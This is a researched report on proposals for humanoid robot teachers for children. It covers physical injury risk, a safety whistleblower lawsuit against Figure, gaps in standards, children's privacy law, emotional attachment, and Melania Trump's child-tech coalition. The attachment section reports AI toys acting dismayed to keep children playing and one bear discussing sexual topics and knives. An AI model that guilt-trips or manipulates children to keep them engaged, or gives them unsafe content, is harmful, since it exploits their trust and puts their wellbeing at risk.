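None of these companies appears to offer a teaching function for its humanoid or to have announced plans for one. According to Sacra's profile of Figure, the company's robot pauses to ask for clarification when it is unsure of a task. This is useful for chores, such as when the robot doesn't know which basket the towels go in, but finding out why a child has misunderstood fractions is much harder.

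## Safety, privacy and attachment when a robot lives with a child

In her keynote, Melania Trump called children's safety "always paramount" but did not say how to ensure it. A robot teacher would work within arm's reach of a child, sometimes with no adult in the room. It could fall on the child, record the family or become a companion the child finds hard to give up. American law protects the data of children under 13 fairly well but does much less to protect them from falling robots or emotional dependence.

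### Why a two-legged robot can injure a child

Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms, more than three times as much as a typical five-year-old. A two-legged robot stands only while its software and motors keep correcting its balance, unlike a robot on four wheels, which stays upright when its battery dies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines self-balancing robots partly as robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

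An emergency stop is harder to design for a humanoid than for a factory's robot arm. On the arm, the button typically cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm still. Cutting power to a standing humanoid could make it fall onto the child. Kneeling before shutting down would be safer, but it takes time and needs working motors and software, which a malfunctioning robot may not have.

A rough estimate of the impact treats the robot as a rigid pole 1.73 meters tall, tipping over from its feet. When its top has dropped 0.63 meters, to the height of a five-year-old's head, the top is moving at √(3 × 9.8 × 0.63), or about 4.3 meters per second (nearly 10 miles per hour), and the robot's heavy body adds to the force of the impact. Many falls would be gentler, because a real robot might bend its knees or catch itself, and some of its surface is soft.

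The arms are dangerous even if the robot never falls. Figure advertises that the motor units in Figure 03's joints can move twice as fast as those in Figure 02, which helps with commercial work. An arm of the same mass moving twice as fast hits with four times the energy. Figure could limit the speed in homes, but its announcement of the robot doesn't mention a limit.

Accidents are also hard to avoid in homes. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who describes children and pets moving unpredictably among half-hidden objects in changing light. Cass thinks that robots must learn from every failure and that humanoid companies are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting the data to do so. As a data company, iMerit has an interest in that conclusion. Still, working safely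 around adults in a factory gives a robot little practice at avoiding a toddler standing behind it.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

The most serious public allegations about the safety of Figure's robots come from Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety. Gruendel had announced Figure's center for the safety of humanoid robots, which would test how well the robots recognized people and animals and avoided injuring them. The company planned to publish quarterly reports on its progress, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

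Figure dismissed Gruendel on September 2, 2025, and he sued in a federal court in California on November 21. His main claim is that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also alleges that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He says the executives he warned included Brett Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg (Landymore, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*).

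Gruendel says he told them that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", as Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, reports. The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) lists the main allegations in the complaint:

- In impact tests, Figure 02 could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull.
- A robot struck a refrigerator hard enough to leave a deep dent, narrowly missing an employee.
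- The company had no formal system for reporting accidents and near misses.
- Someone removed a safety feature because of how it looked, without the safety team's approval.

A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit the allegations in court. According to the complaint, the company told him at the time that the reason was a "change in direction". The discrepancy helps his case a little, but employers often give a gentler reason than the real one. California law also helps him by presuming retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

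As of early December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Even a verdict might not settle whether the robots are dangerous, because one of the laws Gruendel relies on protects an employee who reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. He could win under that law without proving that a robot would fracture a person's skull.

The lawsuit's allegations concern Figure 02. Figure 03 is lighter and has padding, but foam at the pinch points would not necessarily make a blow from its arm harmless. Parents would learn more from published impact tests on Figure 03, with its home settings switched on, than from the lawsuit. In its announcement, the company reports one safety certification, UN38.3, which covers the transport of lithium batteries.

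### Safety standards stop at the factory door

ISO is writing a standard for legged and other self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which experts comment on before a wider vote. It will cover only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even the finished standard would not apply to a robot teacher at home. DIN, the German standards body, lists work on a European version as having begun in January 2026.

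The main standard for industrial robots, which ISO (2025) recently revised, also excludes consumer products for the home. For household robots, the draft on self-balancing machines refers to ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. In January 2026, ISO had a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which might eventually fill part of the gap. That draft's definition of service robots includes those for people of "any age or ability".

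These standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. BMW can insist on them before letting a robot into a factory, but a family has no such leverage and would probably not know which standard to ask for.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

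China is trying to move faster. Its industry ministry has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December 2026 it sought comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, including some on mechanical and electrical safety. These were still unwritten, so they did not yet protect children.

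### Cameras, microphones and training data

A robot needs cameras to avoid stepping on a child, so a family cannot cover them as they might cover a laptop's camera. A robot teacher would also need to hear the child, keep a record of their mistakes and, if it worked as Melania Trump described, analyze their face or voice for signs of emotion.

Each terabyte that Figure's robots upload for training could hold about 440 hours of high-definition video, at a typical streaming rate of 5 megabits per second. In announcing the robot, Figure did not explain how a family could opt out, which rooms the robot would not record or when the company would delete a recording. It may well settle these questions before it sells to families.

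Recordings can reach strangers even when a company does not intend to publish them. In 2022 MIT Technology Review obtained images that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken in people's homes, including one of a woman on a toilet and one of a child on a hallway floor. Workers hired to label the images had posted them in online groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people with these test robots had agreed to share data. A humanoid could record more of a home than a vacuum cleaner can, because it has a higher viewpoint and can open doors.

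Someone operating the robot remotely during a lesson would also see and hear the child. When 1X launched its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for staff to steer the robot through chores it could not yet do, with the owner's permission. Hackers could take over without permission. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including a humanoid, that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take control.

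### What children's privacy law requires

The main American protection against these risks is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It applies to companies whose online services, including connected toys, are aimed at children under 13, and to other companies that know they are collecting personal information from children that young. Before collecting the information, a company must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. Parents can review the information and have it deleted.

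The Federal Trade Commission strengthened the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. The rule already counted images and voice recordings of a child as personal information, and it now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, face templates and gait patterns. A robot with cameras and microphones could collect all of these. Companies must also have a written security program, and they cannot keep children's data indefinitely.

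The rule lets a company process a child's spoken request without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer and then deletes it immediately. This exception could cover a child asking a robot for the time, but it would not cover a tutor that keeps recordings to track a child's reading over several years.

The rule requires a company to get separate parental consent before it gives a child's information to another company to train AI. Figure trains its own models, so it might need only the general consent that parents give when they set up the robot. The rule still forbids a company from making a child hand over more information than an activity reasonably requires, so Figure probably could not require a family to share video of its kitchen in order to get math lessons.

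The commission has enforced these rules against companies that make similar products. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant too long and failed to honor parents' deletion requests. In 2025 the commission accused Apitor, which makes programmable robot toys, of letting a third party in China collect children's locations without parental consent.

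How COPPA would apply to a household robot depends partly on what its maker sells it for. The law would clearly cover a robot advertised as a children's teacher, but it might not cover a laundry robot until the company learned that it was collecting information from a child. Whether it covers recordings of a child who merely walks past is even less clear. If a classmate comes to play, that child's parents may not have agreed to any recording. COPPA also covers only children under 13, although a 14-year-old may have more to keep private than a toddler does.

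### Attachment to a patient machine

Children readily treat robots as companions. In "Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now" (2012), the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children and teenagers spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid that people secretly controlled. An adult then put the robot in a closet while it objected. Most participants believed that the robot had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. Beliefs formed in 15 minutes don't amount to attachment, but a child living with a robot would have years to become attached to it.

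Young children may also defer to robots. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, children aged seven to nine compared the lengths of lines. They got 87% right alone but 75% when a group of small humanoids gave wrong answers first. Adults did not follow the robots. This is a problem for a machine supposed to make children think independently, since a child who trusts it may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

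Most of the newer evidence is about software. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried AI companions. A third had discussed something important with one instead of with a person, but 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. The survey could not show whether the companions made anyone lonelier.

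AI toys are more like the proposed robot teacher because they have bodies and speak to younger children. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several in 2025 and found that some acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. One teddy bear discussed sexual topics and explained where to find knives. The testers were adults looking for failures, so the results don't measure how often a child would encounter this behavior.

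University of Cambridge researchers reported in 2026 on young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs a chatbot. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and cheerfully changed the subject. The study was small, but it illustrates a risk in Melania Trump's promise that "Plato", her proposed robot teacher, would adapt to a child's emotional state. A parent might assume that the robot had comforted a child when it had not detected that the child was upset.

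In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measured and limited their companion chatbots' harms to children. That November, Character.AI, facing lawsuits from families of teenagers who had died by suicide, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

These findings apply only partly to a robot teacher. Teenagers choose a companion chatbot for company and often use it in private, whereas a robot that teaches in the kitchen has a limited purpose, and parents can overhear it. Its body and constant presence could still make it harder to ignore than an app. A company that leased the robot by the month would also have a financial reason to make the child want to keep it.

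The child could then lose the robot suddenly. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would probably stop working. Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news. Embodied later offered software to help owners keep their robots running, but few families could keep a leased humanoid running this way.

### When a robot companion helps

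The qualities that make attachment a risk may also help some children. A shy child may find it easier to practice reading aloud to a robot that does not judge, as the reading study cited earlier suggests, and can repeat a sentence without embarrassment.

The best evidence from homes concerns autistic children. In a 2018 study, Brian Scassellati and colleagues placed a small social robot with 12 families for a month. Each child played social games with the robot and a caregiver for 30 minutes a day. Afterward the children were better at following and directing an adult's attention, even when the robot wasn't there, and caregivers reported more eye contact.

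The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from a month of daily games with a parent. Its design is still a useful model because the robot encouraged the child to interact with another person, ran for half an hour at a time, and did not stay in the home permanently. A robot that is always available and can teach without an adult would lack most of those safeguards.

### Rules on emotional design

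China has gone furthest in proposing limits on how robots affect children emotionally. Its science ministry issued guidelines telling developers of robots for children to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Developers must also make sure people can interrupt the robot and recognize it as a machine.

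The planned mandatory standard on ethics is more specific. It lists childcare among the settings humanoids are entering and would ban them from inducing emotional dependence, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). Users could switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch and would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. The standard would also require automatic protection in private situations and require data to be permanently destroyed when an owner scraps the robot. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry ministry, in its reasons for the draft, called "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" a threat to dignity.

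A switch that turns off emotional interaction would suit a robot teacher, because parents could keep the mathematics lessons without the friendship. A ban on inducing dependence is harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to distinguish inducing dependence from ordinary encouragement. Melania Trump had warned in April that China was pushing AI into education and that limits would hold American children back. By December, China was planning stricter limits on humanoids for children than any in American federal law.

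Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom "Plato" that adapted to a student's emotional state would probably break that rule in France or Poland, two of the countries that presented strategies at the summit. The ban applies to educational institutions, so it might not cover a robot that a family bought for its home.

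In the United States, the closest rule is a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which describes "Plato" fairly well. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, but such reminders would do little for a child whose lessons last 40 minutes.

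### Selling a robot teacher in the United States

A company could sell a robot teacher without federal approval. Manufacturers must report serious defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall of a dangerous product, but the commission has no mandatory standard for household humanoids. Injured families could sue. Because these protections work mainly after something has gone wrong, they give companies little guidance on safe design, and a careless company could sell many robots before regulators or courts act.

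Advertising law would at least limit the educational promises, because companies need evidence for such claims. In 2016 the makers of the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million to settle charges that they had deceived customers, partly by claiming that the games improved performance at school. A company would also need studies to advertise Melania Trump's claim that children will "predictably" become better thinkers, although she can say it to an audience without them.

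Children would also lose some of the privacy protections they have at school if their parents bought the robot privately. FERPA, the federal student records law, applies to schools that receive federal education money, and a district's lawyers can negotiate a supplier's privacy terms. A parent setting up the robot at home would probably accept the company's standard terms.

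## The coalition and AI in schools after the summit

Melania Trump's coalition, Fostering the Future Together, grew from the 45 nations that the White House counted in March to 60 by November 2026, and three of its members hosted regional meetings that month. Schools that teach differently because of the coalition are hard to find. The most specific help for pupils that she announced after the summit went to one rural county in North Carolina. In the same month, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI.

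### The first AI Challenge awards

On June 9, Melania Trump hosted the award ceremony for the Presidential AI Challenge, the student contest she had launched the previous August. IBTimes UK's *Melania Trump Shock* (2026) was mostly about a guest who clapped too early and her reply, "Yes, you could applaud". More than 20,000 students took part in the contest, some of them at Defense Department schools overseas, according to IANS's *AI can transform society, says Melania Trump* (2026). That number equals about one in 2,500 of the nearly 50 million students in American public schools.

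The contest was more concrete than the proposal for "Plato", because students built things that judges could examine. But it shows little about what AI does for ordinary pupils, since children who enter a national technology contest are probably already keen and capable.

In her speech, the First Lady talked more about AI's effects on society than about the winners. She said that AI would make public programs more efficient and "deliver more personalized education", which is also the main idea behind "Plato", though this time without a robot. She also told the students to keep using AI "as a muse". In January she had told children to treat it as a tool and to lead with their own ideas. The new advice gives AI a larger part in a child's thinking, because a muse supplies the ideas.

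### A robot arm in North Carolina

On September 15 she visited Mountain View Elementary in Ashe County, which has about 27,000 people and is in the northwest of the state. Pupils demonstrated robots and chatbots, and two had to coach her through operating a robotic arm, as IBTimes UK's *Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Past Resurfaces* (2026) describes. She said the United States had to lead on AI, according to PBS News' *First lady Melania Trump says kids need to learn AI 'to lead'* (2026).

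The children controlled these robots rather than taking lessons from them. Guiding a robotic arm makes a child plan a movement, watch it go wrong and try again. That is much closer to the First Lady's January advice than lessons from a humanoid would be.

During the visit, Melania Trump announced support for Ashe County's schools involving StudyFetch, a commercial AI platform that turns course materials into flashcards and quizzes and includes an AI tutor. Neira (2026), in *Melania Trump's unexpected gift to elementary students sparks debate over AI*, calls it a gift, which suggests that the schools would pay nothing, at least at first. The county would need to know how long the free access lasts and what it costs afterward, because schools may find it hard to give up a platform once they have built lessons around it.

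Free access alone may also achieve little. Many elementary pupils, for example, never used the reading and writing platform. Ashe County's pupils will probably get more from StudyFetch if their teachers plan lessons around it, as teachers did in Sierra Leone.

The county could test whether the platform helps, at very little cost, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its classes in the first term and to the rest in the second, then comparing the two groups' test scores from the first term. With so few schools, only a fairly large effect would be distinguishable from chance, but even a rough answer would be useful to other rural districts.

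The American Federation of Teachers' May plan would have ruled out the gift for an elementary school.

### Fifty-seven countries and six companies

A week later, on September 22, Melania Trump gathered the coalition in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. IANS's *Melania Trump expands child-tech coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition by then had 57 member countries and six new corporate partners: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Intel, Starlink and Zoom. Apple's Tim Cook and the chief executive of PayPal also attended.

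Three of the new partners, Adobe, Google and Zoom, were among the eight companies Melania Trump had named at the State Department in March. The other five, OpenAI, Palantir, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, were not among the new partners. They may have been helping without a formal partnership, so their absence is weak evidence that any of them had lost interest. Starlink, which provides satellite internet, could be the most useful addition, since a village school without a connection cannot use the other companies' tools.

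According to the White House page, companies contribute cheap or free tools to the coalition, and each country pays for its own travel and for keeping its promises. IBTimes UK's *Nearly 60 Nations Back Melania Trump Tech Coalition Funded by Corporate Giants* (2026) gives the impression that the companies pay for the coalition itself. A free software license can be valuable, but it does not cover laptops, electricity or teachers' training time. It also costs a software company little to provide and may bring in paying customers later.

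In her speech, the First Lady said that AI, video calling, mobile computers, self-driving vehicles, virtual environments and biometric identification had moved from science fiction into everyday life, according to IANS. She had used the same theme in her "robots are here" speech a year earlier, but this time she apparently mentioned no robots other than self-driving vehicles. IANS's reports of her June and September speeches do not mention humanoid teachers, and she had already left "Plato" out of her opinion piece in April.

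She also said that "access alone is not empowerment" and that children had to learn to use the tools wisely. That advice fits the results of the Tennessee trial better than her March promise that "Plato" would always be available.

### Meetings in Saint Kitts, Manila and Warsaw

At the New York meeting she announced four more events for the rest of 2026. The White House publicized them again on November 10 in *First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future Together Grows Its International Momentum* (2026), which describes the coalition as "accelerating its global mission".

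| Event | Host | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean summit, Saint Kitts | Diani Prince-Drew, Saint Kitts and Nevis | November 13 | Investment in digital education |
| Meeting of Southeast Asian leaders' spouses, Manila | Liza Araneta-Marcos, Philippines | November | AI in education, educational technology, online safety and digital skills |
| European conference, Warsaw | Marta Nawrocka, Poland | November 18–19 | Children's safety online |
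| G20 event, Miami | Melania Trump, United States | Planned for December | Not yet announced in September |

Prince-Drew gave the most practical of the hosts' speeches. She argued that schools needed reliable internet, suitable buildings and trained teachers as well as devices. *Mrs. Prince-Drew calls for greater investment in digital education and innovation* (2026), from her government's press service, SKNIS, lists what the country was already doing, including bringing back a program to give each student a laptop. She also praised a local robotics association where young people, as in North Carolina, were building technology rather than being taught by it. The association had led the development of a digital health record system.

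She called for sustained investment but, in the press service's account, named no sum or donor. She said she hoped the day's discussions would lead to practical commitments.

The preparations in Manila seem to have been more substantial than the event itself. In October, the Philippine First Lady met government agencies and the Child Protection Network to discuss how they could work together, and Marc Beckman, an adviser to Melania Trump, joined them. *Liza advances child protection* (Ayeng, 2026) quotes her as writing, "We're now turning the conversation into action". The main aim was to protect Filipino children from the risks of AI, and the second was to expand their access to it.

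The November meeting promoted the four topics that *Next stop for FL* (Ayeng, 2026) calls the initiative's core pillars. Delegates had discussed the same four at the State Department in March, so the program had not become more specific in eight months. Araneta-Marcos wrote afterward that the future might be digital, but that children "should never have to navigate it alone", a view that few of the teachers who objected to "Plato" would dispute.

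### Poland's pledge

Of the promises made in March, Poland's has the clearest link to a later event. Adam Andruszkiewicz, a minister in the Polish president's office, said that the Warsaw conference carried out declarations Marta Nawrocka had made during her March visit to the United States. *Ich przyszłość. Nasza odpowiedzialność* (2026), a report in the Polish daily Nasz Dziennik, lists the Lithuanian first lady, the Romanian president's partner and an envoy from Melania Trump among the guests.

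The organizers also invited people with power over the subject, including the chair of the Polish parliament's committee on digital affairs, the head of the broadcasting regulator, the children's ombudsman and a senior officer from the cybercrime police. A first lady cannot change the law in Poland or the United States, so bringing these officials together was probably the most useful thing Nawrocka could do.

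She called for little government action, though. In her speech, reported in Nasz Dziennik's *Bezpieczeństwo dzieci w przestrzeni cyfrowej* (2026), she said that parents could not shift responsibility for raising children onto the state and its officials. She promoted her foundation's project, which teaches children to recognize and resist verbal abuse. She also admitted that one conference would not solve every problem.

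In a video message, Melania Trump called Poland's commitment inspiring and said that 60 states had formally joined the coalition, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Melania Trump o zaangażowaniu Polski na rzecz dzieci* (2026). That is a third more than the 45 nations at the March summit, although the two numbers are not quite comparable because attending the summit and joining the coalition were separate.

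### Laws, pilots and studies

Poland, the Philippines and Saint Kitts and Nevis hosted regional meetings, one of the steps Melania Trump had suggested in March. That was the easiest of those steps, since drafting a law or conducting a study would take more work, but either would also produce something lasting.

The accounts of the three November meetings don't mention any new law, classroom pilot or study that grew out of the March pledges, but this doesn't show that the pledges led to nothing. Governments often take more than eight months to pass a law, and an education ministry could act on an idea from the summit without crediting the coalition.

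The laptop program in Saint Kitts and Nevis benefits students, but it revives an old program, and the government may well have brought it back without the coalition. The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone, the best evidence on AI tutoring from any country at the summit, is also hard to credit to the coalition because Google and its partners ran it months before the summit.

With Google now a partner, the coalition could repeat the Sierra Leone trial in several of its 60 member countries to learn whether the result holds in richer countries, in other languages or with younger children. That would cost far less than buying humanoids for even a few hundred families.

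The coalition's rules do little to encourage such work. According to the White House page, spouses can make their commitments in writing or in public, and each country is offered a "brand package" for publicity, but the page lists no requirement to report what the commitments achieved. The number of members is easier to report, but a yearly list of the tools each country had adopted, and of how many children used them, would answer most of the question.

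### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

While Melania Trump was promoting AI in Ashe County, much larger school systems were moving to restrict it. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI use by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium covering all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

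Both districts had reversed decisions about AI before. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block about four months later. Los Angeles introduced its own AI chatbot for students, Ed, in March 2024 and withdrew it within months, after the company that built it ran into financial trouble. The Los Angeles case may be relevant to Ashe County, since a free platform is useful only while its supplier keeps it running.

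The new restrictions are stricter than the AFT's plan, which would allow supervised AI use above elementary school. New York's ban extends through middle school, and the Los Angeles moratorium includes high school students, some of whom will use AI at work or in college within a year.

The evidence supports New York's age limit better than the wider pause in Los Angeles. The better trial results mostly came from teenagers and adults, so New York's younger students may not lose much under the limit. High school students can also harm their own learning with AI, but that is a reason to control its use rather than forbid it.

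A moratorium is easier to defend if the district uses the time for research. Los Angeles has enough schools to run a better trial of AI tutors than any published in 2026, but it would need to make an exception for the students taking part. Exceptions will also matter for students with disabilities, who may depend on software that simplifies text, and for classes on how AI works, which are hard to teach without showing students any AI.

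Enforcement will be difficult in both cities. Search engines and word processors now include generative AI, so a district has to find and disable these features on its own devices, and it has little control over the phone a student uses for homework.

For the same reason, neither policy would stop a family from using a robot teacher at home. This partly supports Melania Trump's argument that AI could be an equalizer. If a tutor does help older students, a public school that forbids it leaves the benefit to children whose parents can pay for one.

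### "Super intelligence" for students

The First Lady continued to promote AI to students. In November she outlined a new initiative that encourages students to use "super intelligence" to solve problems in their communities, as Giella reported. The term usually means AI far more capable than any person, but she seems to have meant the AI that students can already use. The plan closely resembles the Presidential AI Challenge.

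Giella places it alongside the President's 2025 order on AI education and the Education Department's guidance on spending federal grants on AI. These policies can make AI cheaper for districts that want it, but they cannot force any district to use it. Federal money covers only about a tenth of what American public schools spend, and federal law forbids the department from controlling what they teach, so Ashe County could accept StudyFetch and Los Angeles could keep it out.
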